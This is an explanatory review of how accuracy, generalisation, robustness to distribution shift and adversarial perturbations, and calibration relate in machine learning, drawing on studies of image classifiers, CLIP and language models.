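# Accuracy, robustness and generalisation in machine learning: does improving one improve the others?

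## What accuracy, robustness, generalisation and predictability measure

A machine learning program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system gives the right answer. Generalisation is how well it does on cases that were not in its training examples. Robustness is how well it keeps giving right answers when something about the input changes. Predictability is how well a user can tell beforehand when the system will be right. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and only experiments can show whether raising accuracy also raises the rest.

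A program that takes a photograph of an animal and returns the name of the species will serve as the example here.

### Training, testing and the background of the picture

Developers build such a classifier from training data, which here means photographs labelled with the correct species. The ordinary method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model only to make its average error on those photographs as low as possible. In symbols, ERM minimises (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over models f, where n is the number of photographs, xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong answer.

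A large model can memorise its training examples, so low training error alone is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore also test the model on held-out data, which come from the same source but are not used in training. The share of correct answers on this test is the in-distribution (ID) accuracy. A distribution is a source of data together with how often it yields each kind of case. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a good held-out score certifies future performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. Any difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use is a distribution shift, and accuracy on data from a different source is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

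*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a thought experiment that shows how a model can have high ID accuracy but low OOD accuracy. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can reach low training error with a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but elsewhere either doesn't predict it or predicts the opposite. Testing on held-out photographs doesn't reveal the problem, because the cows in them stand in pastures too.

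ERM is working correctly when this happens, as a numerical example from the same paper shows. The task is to predict Y, which equals its cause X₁ plus random noise of variance 10. A second quantity, X₂, equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Least-squares regression puts a weight of 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂, which is only an effect of Y, like the pasture around the cow. On data from the same source this is the right choice, because the mean squared error is about 0.9, against 10 for a predictor that uses X₁ alone. But if X₂ is one million in a new setting, for reasons unrelated to Y, the prediction is off by roughly 900,000, while the predictor that uses X₁ alone does as well as before.

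Field data show the same weakness in a less extreme form. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, so each location has a nearly constant background. They tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same locations and on pictures from nine locations absent from the training data. The species and the region stayed the same. Error was 19.06% at the known locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal removed most of the background and cut both errors by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio of the error at new locations to the error at known ones rose slightly, from about 2.2 to 2.4.

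The background also matters for newer models trained on far more data. CLIP models are trained on images from the web with their captions, and they classify a photograph by comparing it with short text descriptions. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted wildlife photographs by background and found that one CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass. For vultures, the figures were 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% against trees. These gaps overstate the typical case because the researchers used this model to pick species and backgrounds on which its accuracy varied. Other CLIP models, not used in the selection, still lost between 9 and 24 percentage points on average across the 45 species. The comparison is between common and uncommon backgrounds rather than strictly ID and OOD ones, since a web-sized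 collection probably includes some polar bears on grass.

### Three properties called robustness

The camera traps test robustness to natural distribution shift, where real, unaltered inputs come from a new place, time or source. Even here, "more robust" can mean either higher accuracy on the shifted data or a smaller drop from the standard test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a hypothetical model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one with another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data by one percentage point, but it is much less robust as measured by the drop, because it loses 14 points and the first loses 5. A claim that accuracy and robustness conflict may therefore depend on which measure it uses.

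Robustness to adversarial perturbation is a model's ability to answer correctly when someone makes small changes to an input to cause an error. The tester limits the size of the changes. Taori and colleagues, for example, let every pixel change by at most two brightness levels out of 255 in one test. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the limit. It can never exceed accuracy on the unchanged inputs. In practice, an algorithm searches for the worst change and can miss changes that would cause an error, so measured robust accuracy tends to be too high.

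Taori and colleagues found that image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes transferred little or not at all to natural ones. They tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, some with artificial noise, blur, fog or adversarial changes and others with unmodified photographs from new sources. Models given adversarial training, which means training on perturbed examples, were a partial exception on video. Their accuracy across neighbouring frames was higher than their ordinary accuracy would have predicted, by 6.7 points on average in one collection. Among models of one common design, however, those with adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the same design without it.

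Robustness to harmless rewording or reformatting matters mostly for language models, which take text as input. A change is harmless if it preserves the meaning and wasn't chosen to make the model fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of one customer who writes "cancel my subscription" and another who writes "end my plan". They measure this kind of robustness as accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

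A ratio of averages can hide changes in individual answers. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the ratio stays at 1. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 13 language models on four benchmarks (standard test sets) of factual questions and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but many individual questions flipped between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Some sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and found that much of the apparent variation came from rigid scoring that rejected correct answers in unexpected words. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the meaning of each answer. That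 result concerns variation in overall scores and model rankings, so it does not account for the flips on single questions, but measuring those flips also depends on accurate marking.

### Three senses of "unpredictable output"

A system is sometimes called unpredictable because it gives different answers to the same input. An ordinary trained image classifier returns the same label each time it receives the same file, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. So do AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Suppose one agent always completes the same seven tasks out of ten and never the other three, while another completes each of the ten on 70% of attempts. Both have an accuracy of 70%,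 but only the first agent's user can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

A perfectly repeatable system can still fail often where users expect it to succeed. For example, a CLIP model may fail every time to recognise the polar bear in the same photo of a bear on grass. A user who has seen it recognise nearly every bear on snow, and who finds the bear on grass no harder to recognise, will still be surprised. To measure this kind of unpredictability, researchers need to know what people expected as well as which answers were right.

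The remaining sense is confident error, in which the system attaches high confidence to a wrong answer. Many models give a number with each answer that users can read as the probability that it is right. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. The usual test sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so a perfect score is zero. If a model names 100 animals with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, that bin has a gap of 20 percentage points.

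Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check.

The background of an image can affect a model's confidence as well as its answer. When Beery and colleagues gave a commercial labelling service a photograph of cows on a beach, its top five labels were of the type "water" and "seashore", all with confidence of at least 0.97, and none named an animal. Each label may well have been true, but a user could not have told from the confidence scores that the service had missed the cows.

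In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three vision-language models, including CLIP, on pictures of water birds and land birds against matching and mismatched backgrounds. The models answered only when the margin between the scores of the best and second-best class passed a threshold, set to accept about 80% of pictures. In the combination of bird and background that the models answered least often, the share answered was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Changing the background behind the same bird changed the margin, so the models' apparent confidence about the bird partly reflected whether the background matched it. With OpenAI's CLIP, 28.1% of accepted answers in the worst combination were still wrong, compared with 22.7% under a reference rule that ignored these combinations. An alternative score narrowed the gaps in the share answered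 to between 4 and 6 points, but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second collection of photographs, it raised error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points.

### What theory guarantees

The classical mathematics of distribution shift limits how far ID and OOD accuracy can differ. Write D for the training distribution, D′ for the new one and acc for a model's accuracy on each. In the simple form that Miller and colleagues use,

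|acc_D − acc_D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d is a distance between the two distributions, such as the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event. If pasture photographs and beach photographs come from nearly the same distribution, a classifier must do nearly as well on both. The camera-trap result can be read backwards through this inequality: a difference of 22 points in accuracy implies a distance of about 0.22 or more.

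The inequality gives a range for OOD accuracy but doesn't imply any trend within that range. For example, if the distance were 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have an OOD accuracy anywhere from 70% to 100%, and a model with 95% ID accuracy could have one anywhere from 75% to 100%. The model with the higher ID accuracy could score 76% on the new data while the other scores 95%, or the reverse.

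In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved a more careful form of the bound, with a separate term for cases where the correct labels differ between the two sources. They also noted that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from a finite sample of arbitrary data, and that it counts every difference between the sources, including those that could never affect the classifier. Their improved version considers only the classifiers that a given method could produce. It measures how much more often any two of them can disagree on one source than on the other, and adds λ, the best single classifier's combined error on both sources.

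For cows and camels, λ is small because a classifier that used the animal's shape would do well anywhere. The bound is still loose, because a classifier that uses shape and one that uses landscape agree on almost every pasture photograph but disagree on beach photographs, and the improved distance counts this kind of difference. The theory therefore accounts for the risk of relying on landscape, but a developer cannot tell from the bound alone whether the next gain in ID accuracy will come from shape or from landscape.

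On many natural shifts, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracy to be an almost exact linear function of ID accuracy after rescaling, a far more regular relationship than the bound requires. They called this pattern accuracy on the line. The relationship is far less regular for adversarial changes, where they note that models with comparable ID accuracy can differ widely in adversarial accuracy depending on their training. A model can also be erratic or overconfident on data exactly like its training data, so a small distance between distributions does not ensure repeatability or calibration.

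### Counting unpredictable errors

Higher accuracy does guarantee one thing: fewer errors of all kinds together on the data where it was measured. How many unpredictable errors remain depends on the mix. For any of the senses above,

frequency of unpredictable errors = error rate × share of errors that are unpredictable.

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two events both happen. Pan and colleagues write operational risk in the same form, as the probability of a violation times its expected severity if it occurs.

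A more accurate model can still make unpredictable errors more often, if a large enough share of its errors are unpredictable. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% and 30% of its errors are unpredictable, so a user meets an unpredictable error in 3% of cases. If the error rate falls to 4% and the unpredictable share rises to 60%, the frequency of unpredictable errors falls to 2.4%. If the share rises to 90% instead, the frequency increases to 3.6%. The break-even share is 75%, because the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 and the share must rise by the same factor to cancel the gain. Once the error rate drops below 3%, unpredictable errors are less frequent than they were originally, even if every error is unpredictable.

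Studies often report only one of the factors that determine what users will encounter. For example, error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. This fraction can rise while random failures become rarer, if total error falls faster. To find how much random error users will encounter, readers have to multiply error-incoherence by the total error.

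The effect on robustness also depends on how a model is improved. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP models of different sizes that other developers had trained on the same dataset of two billion images. The average drop in accuracy from common to uncommon backgrounds was 20.0 points for the smallest model and 10.6 for the largest. When the dataset for the smallest design grew from 400 million images to two billion, the drop barely changed, from 20.9 points to 20.0. There is therefore no single answer to whether improving accuracy improves robustness, even for animals in front of scenery. Experiments can test, more narrowly, which changes to a model's size, data or training method raise both together, and for which kinds of failure.

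## Image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes

Ordinary training gives an image classifier almost no protection against adversarial perturbations, even when the classifier is very accurate. Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 92.20% of unaltered test photographs correctly, but none when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, which people usually don't notice. Developers who want robust accuracy therefore have to train for it, and this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs (ID accuracy, called standard accuracy in research on adversarial changes). Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether this loss is avoidable.

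### Training on the worst version of each image

While ERM lowers the average loss on the training images as they are, adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and δ is the attacker's change to image x. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means no pixel value may change by more than ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 levels out of 255 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.031. Some experiments instead limit ‖δ‖₂, the straight-line length of the whole change. This lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot.

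Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so the training program searches for a bad change to each image:

1. It starts from a random change within the limit.
2. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.
3. It moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction and pulls back any pixel that has crossed the limit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often ten times.
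5. It adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the original label.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training iteration with a ten-step search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Testers use the same kind of search to measure robust accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists five earlier defences for CIFAR-10 whose robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% under a stronger attack. Adversarial training achieved about 47%.

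### What the training costs

Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. In each row below, the limit on the attacker was the same in training and testing.

| Images | Limit per pixel | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
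|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 29.45% | 95.05% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 0.00% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

Training a classifier to resist small changes to images of digits did not lower its standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell further as the limit on the size of the changes increased. At a limit of 8/255, it fell by 12.6 percentage points, while robust accuracy rose by 41.9 points. Training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered photographs gave 84.72% standard and 37.56% robust accuracy, so standard accuracy was higher and robust accuracy lower than with altered photographs alone.

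They found the same decline on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs from ImageNet that they grouped into broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, later measured the decline when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.005, a little over one brightness level. Ordinary training gave 93.47% standard and 7.89% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 90.33% and 82.25%. Adversarial training therefore lowered standard accuracy by about 3 points and raised robust accuracy by about 74. This was a much smaller loss for the robustness gained than on CIFAR-10, but the attacker was also much weaker.

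Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy instead of lowering it when they trained on small subsets of MNIST, because the altered digits acted as extra training examples. As they added data, ordinary training gave higher standard accuracy than adversarial training.

### A task on which the two goals must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that on some tasks no training method can avoid the trade-off. In their example task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and d weak ones.

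The strong feature, x₁, equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 4/√d = 0.04, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51.6% of the time. But the sum of all the weak features, divided by √d, has mean 4y and variance 1, so its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time.

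An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.08, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The sum then has the wrong sign more than 99.99% of the time. The strong feature, x₁, is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has standard and robust accuracy of p.

The theorem says that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

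δp/(1 − p)

against this attacker, for p of at least one half. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack. With 99.9% standard accuracy the limit falls to 1.9%, while with 95% it is 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ achieves.

The proof depends on inputs where x₁ indicates one label and the weak features indicate the other. Without an attacker, such an input arises when x₁ is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases if p = 0.95. With the attacker, it arises when x₁ is right and the attacker has flipped the weak features, which happens in the other 95%. The inputs look identical in both situations but the correct answers are opposite. Let b be the share of these conflicting inputs on which the classifier sides with x₁, and let a be the share of the remaining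 inputs on which it answers against all its evidence. Then

standard error = pa + (1 − p)b,

robust accuracy ≤ (1 − p)a + pb.

If standard error is at most 0.01, b can be at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the classifier follows x₁ on at most a fifth of the conflicting inputs. Under attack, those are the only conflicting inputs it classifies correctly, so its accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Any errors included in a would reduce the maximum b and lower this limit.

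ERM uses the weak features in this task because they improve ID accuracy, as the pasture behind the cow did. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear method trained in the ordinary way reaches at least 99% standard accuracy and at most 1% robust accuracy. The adversarial version gives the weak features no weight, and its standard and robust accuracy are both p. More data would not help, since the theorem holds even for a classifier fitted to the exact data distribution.

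A similar pattern appeared in a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave weight only to pixels whose correlation with the label exceeded a threshold, which rose with the size of the change the attacker could make.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

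Zhang and colleagues turned the trade-off into a setting that a developer can adjust. They start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker could push across its decision boundary, the point where its answer changes, because they lie close to it. One CIFAR-10 model had 84.92% standard accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy. Its robust error was therefore 43.4%, made up of 15.1 points of natural error and 28.3 points of boundary error.

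Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. It minimises the average of

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and its altered version, whether or not either answer is correct. The weight β sets the balance between them (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered standard accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01% and raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 44.68%. Raising it further to 5 lowered standard accuracy to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy only to 50.64%. For each point of robust accuracy gained, standard accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point in the first increase and almost a full point in the second. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by only 0.25 points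 and raised robust accuracy by 4.6.

Their example of an unavoidable conflict is simpler than that of Tsipras and colleagues. In it, a line is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker who can move any point by ε can always push it into a stripe with the other label, so robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has an error of 50% with or without the attack. Both examples require inputs with different labels to be close enough for the attacker to change one into the other, and the main objection to the theorem is that photographs with different labels are not that close.

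### How far apart photographs of different classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair were 0.212 apart, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.031 cannot move either image even halfway to the other. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST, where the usual limit is 0.1, and 0.180 on Restricted ImageNet, where the usual limit is 0.005. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094, compared with a limit of 0.031, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. Test images were about as far from training images with different labels.

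Yang and colleagues then proved that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against changes of up to r. This classifier chooses the class whose nearest possible image is closest to the input. An attacker who changes an image by up to r leaves it within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the answer stays correct. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. The theorem does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, because noise makes its two classes overlap.

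The measurements support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite collections of images, while the theorem concerns every image that could occur. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, random variation alone would make even the closest pair with opposite labels differ by about 4 units in at least one feature. The attacker needs a change of only 0.08 to defeat an accurate classifier. Large distances between examples are normal in data with many features, so they cannot rule out the kind of conflict in the theorem.

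The ideal classifier also requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies, and a real classifier has to learn this from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier may not be learnable even when one exists and ordinary learning works well. It supports this with a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier, and for which a simple algorithm finds a classifier with perfect standard accuracy.

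Yang and colleagues' experiments show that training methods account for part of the loss. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered training images but only 83.51% of unaltered test images. Its robust accuracy was 50 points lower on test images than on training images. They therefore added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and often improves generalisation. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES model's standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%. Standard accuracy was almost unchanged at 84.69%, nine points below ordinary training. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

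### How much of the loss comes from limited data

The gap between training and test images suggests that the model has too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more of them than ordinary learning. In their task, each example is a list of d numbers that vary randomly around one centre for the label +1 and around the opposite centre for −1. They set the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. For robust accuracy, the number of examples n that a learner needs satisfies

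c/log d ≤ n/(ε²√d) ≤ c′,

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed ε, the requirement therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and the square root of that is about 55.

The lower limit applies to every learning method. With few examples, a learner has only a rough estimate of the two centres, and an attacker can shift inputs just enough to erase any difference between the classes that the learner could have learned. With enough data, one classifier can do well on both accuracy and robustness, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where more data does not remove the conflict.

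The amount of extra data needed for robust accuracy depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every feature is +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robust accuracy. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding layer at the front of the network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, with more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

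Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explained how limited data can also make robust training lower standard accuracy. For example, suppose a model predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the true weights are 1 and 0. With no data on these two features, a training method that chooses the smallest weights consistent with the data sets both to 0. If it is then given one correctly labelled extra example with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the weights must sum to 1, so it sets both to 0.5. This brings the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second further away. If x₁ has a variance of 1 in the real data and x₂ has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The extra example makes the model less accurate, even though its label is correct, because there are too few examples to determine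 both weights.

They proposed robust self-training as a remedy. An ordinary model first learns from the labelled images and then labels many unlabelled ones. A second model trains adversarially on both sets. They proved that, in their linear setting with unlimited unlabelled data, this never gives a higher error on unaltered inputs than ordinary training. They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and adversarial changes limited to 8/255.

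| Training method | Extra unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised standard and robust accuracy for both robust methods. They also raised the standard accuracy of ordinary training to 96.4%, which is the fair comparison for robust self-training. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 4.6 points with the extra images, compared with 7.9 points without them. Adding the images without adversarial training produced no robustness.

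The trade-off also depends on which changes the attacker can make. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained models to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts in position, standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised them to 95.8% and 75.1%.

Unlabelled images help because only part of the task requires labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability, which is whether the answer stays the same when the image changes. A model can learn stability from unlabelled images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that training on 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a large unlabelled set gave robust accuracy comparable to that of the best method at the time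 using all 50,000 training labels.

The effect of adding labelled data is less consistent. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training gave higher standard accuracy than ordinary training on small samples of MNIST, but lower accuracy on large ones. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap. The size of the adversarial changes may explain some of this disagreement. Raghunathan and colleagues describe theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the gap first grows and then disappears with more data if the changes are small, but persists even with unlimited data if they are large enough to alter the correct answer.

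### How large a robust model has to be

A model can also be too small to be both accurate and robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. A low constant means that a small change to an image can have only a small effect. For n training examples with d features each and a model with p parameters, they proved that

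Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly (excess fit/σ) × √(nd/p).

Here σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels, and the excess fit is how far the model's training error falls below that noise. A model with about n parameters can fit the examples, but its constant must be at least on the order of √d. To keep the constant from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, n is 60,000 and nd is about 47 million.

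The formula comes from counting possible models. A smooth function of many features takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so any particular function with Lipschitz constant L has a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²) of matching n noisy labels, where d is the number of features. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging, L must be at least about √(nd/p).

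Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Using an estimate of 15 to 150 such ways, the law predicts 1 million to 10 million parameters. The same reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion for ImageNet, but the networks researchers had robustly trained on it had only 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The law limits the total length of a change, while the experiments limited the change to each pixel. The law also concerns fit to the training data, not accuracy on new images.

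The law applies only to models that fit part of the noise in their training labels, so a developer may be able to avoid it by stopping training earlier. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant over most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and proves a weaker limit, proportional to √(n/p), under which about n parameters may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that later work has extended the law to the losses that classifiers commonly use. In all these versions, size makes a robust model possible but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

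### How much of the gap data and scale have closed

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improves with larger models and more data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images from image generators of varying quality. They fitted a formula that predicts loss from network size, number of images and image quality. Larger networks, more images and better images all helped. Their best model used 300 million artificial images and reached 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, three percentage points above the previous record.

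In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues described 47% as the best published result. Six years of work closed roughly half the gap between that result and the standard accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers, which is now about 100%. The real improvement may be slightly larger, because Bartoldson and colleagues used a stronger combination of attacks than the earlier tests did.

Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

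Part of the remaining gap comes from attacks that change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would also score only about 90% on the test for this reason. One altered photograph of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. This is another reason not to read too much into the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. The nearest photograph of another class in the collection may be 0.212 away, but for some photographs an image that people would label differently lies within 0.031. If the ceiling is 90%, the rise from 47% to 74% closed a little over 60% of the gap.

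Language models are harder to assess in this way, because text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness and an attacker can write anything. Bartoldson and colleagues see the lack of a strong defence even for CIFAR-10 as a worrying sign for large general-purpose models. Their results suggest that making a model larger can help when developers also train it against attacks. Very accurate ordinary classifiers have near-zero robust accuracy, which gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone would protect a language model.

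### Whether adversarial robustness carries over to natural shift

Adversarially trained models seem to rely on features that make more sense to people. Tsipras and colleagues calculated which pixels most affected each model's loss. The result looked like noise for ordinary models but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained models. The researchers also attacked the adversarially trained models with much larger changes than those allowed in training, and the altered images often looked like another class, such as a primate that now resembled a dog.

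Adversarial training may not help with natural shifts, because a feature that is hard for an attacker to flip can still be spurious. The green pasture behind a cow covers much of the photograph, and changing each pixel by a few levels will not turn it into desert. Adversarial training could therefore lead a classifier to ignore faint but valid details of the cow and keep relying on the pasture. In Taori and colleagues' tests on natural shifts, adversarial training helped on some measures for video and hurt on others, which is consistent with this explanation.

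Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when each outcome should occur. They summarise earlier work by Moayeri and colleagues (2022), which found that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. They study a linear classifier on data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it in only a set share of the training data, for example 95%. They vary this share and how clearly each feature separates the two labels. They train one classifier on clean data, use it to create adversarial changes, and train a second classifier on the changed data. They compare both classifiers on data where the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

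If the spurious feature is clearer than the core one and nearly always matches the label in training, training with adversarial changes makes the classifier worse on the new data. If the core feature is clearer, training with changes limited for each feature can improve it, even when the spurious correlation is very strong. This training also helps in a wide range of cases when the correlation is moderate. Training with changes limited by total length brought no consistent improvement.

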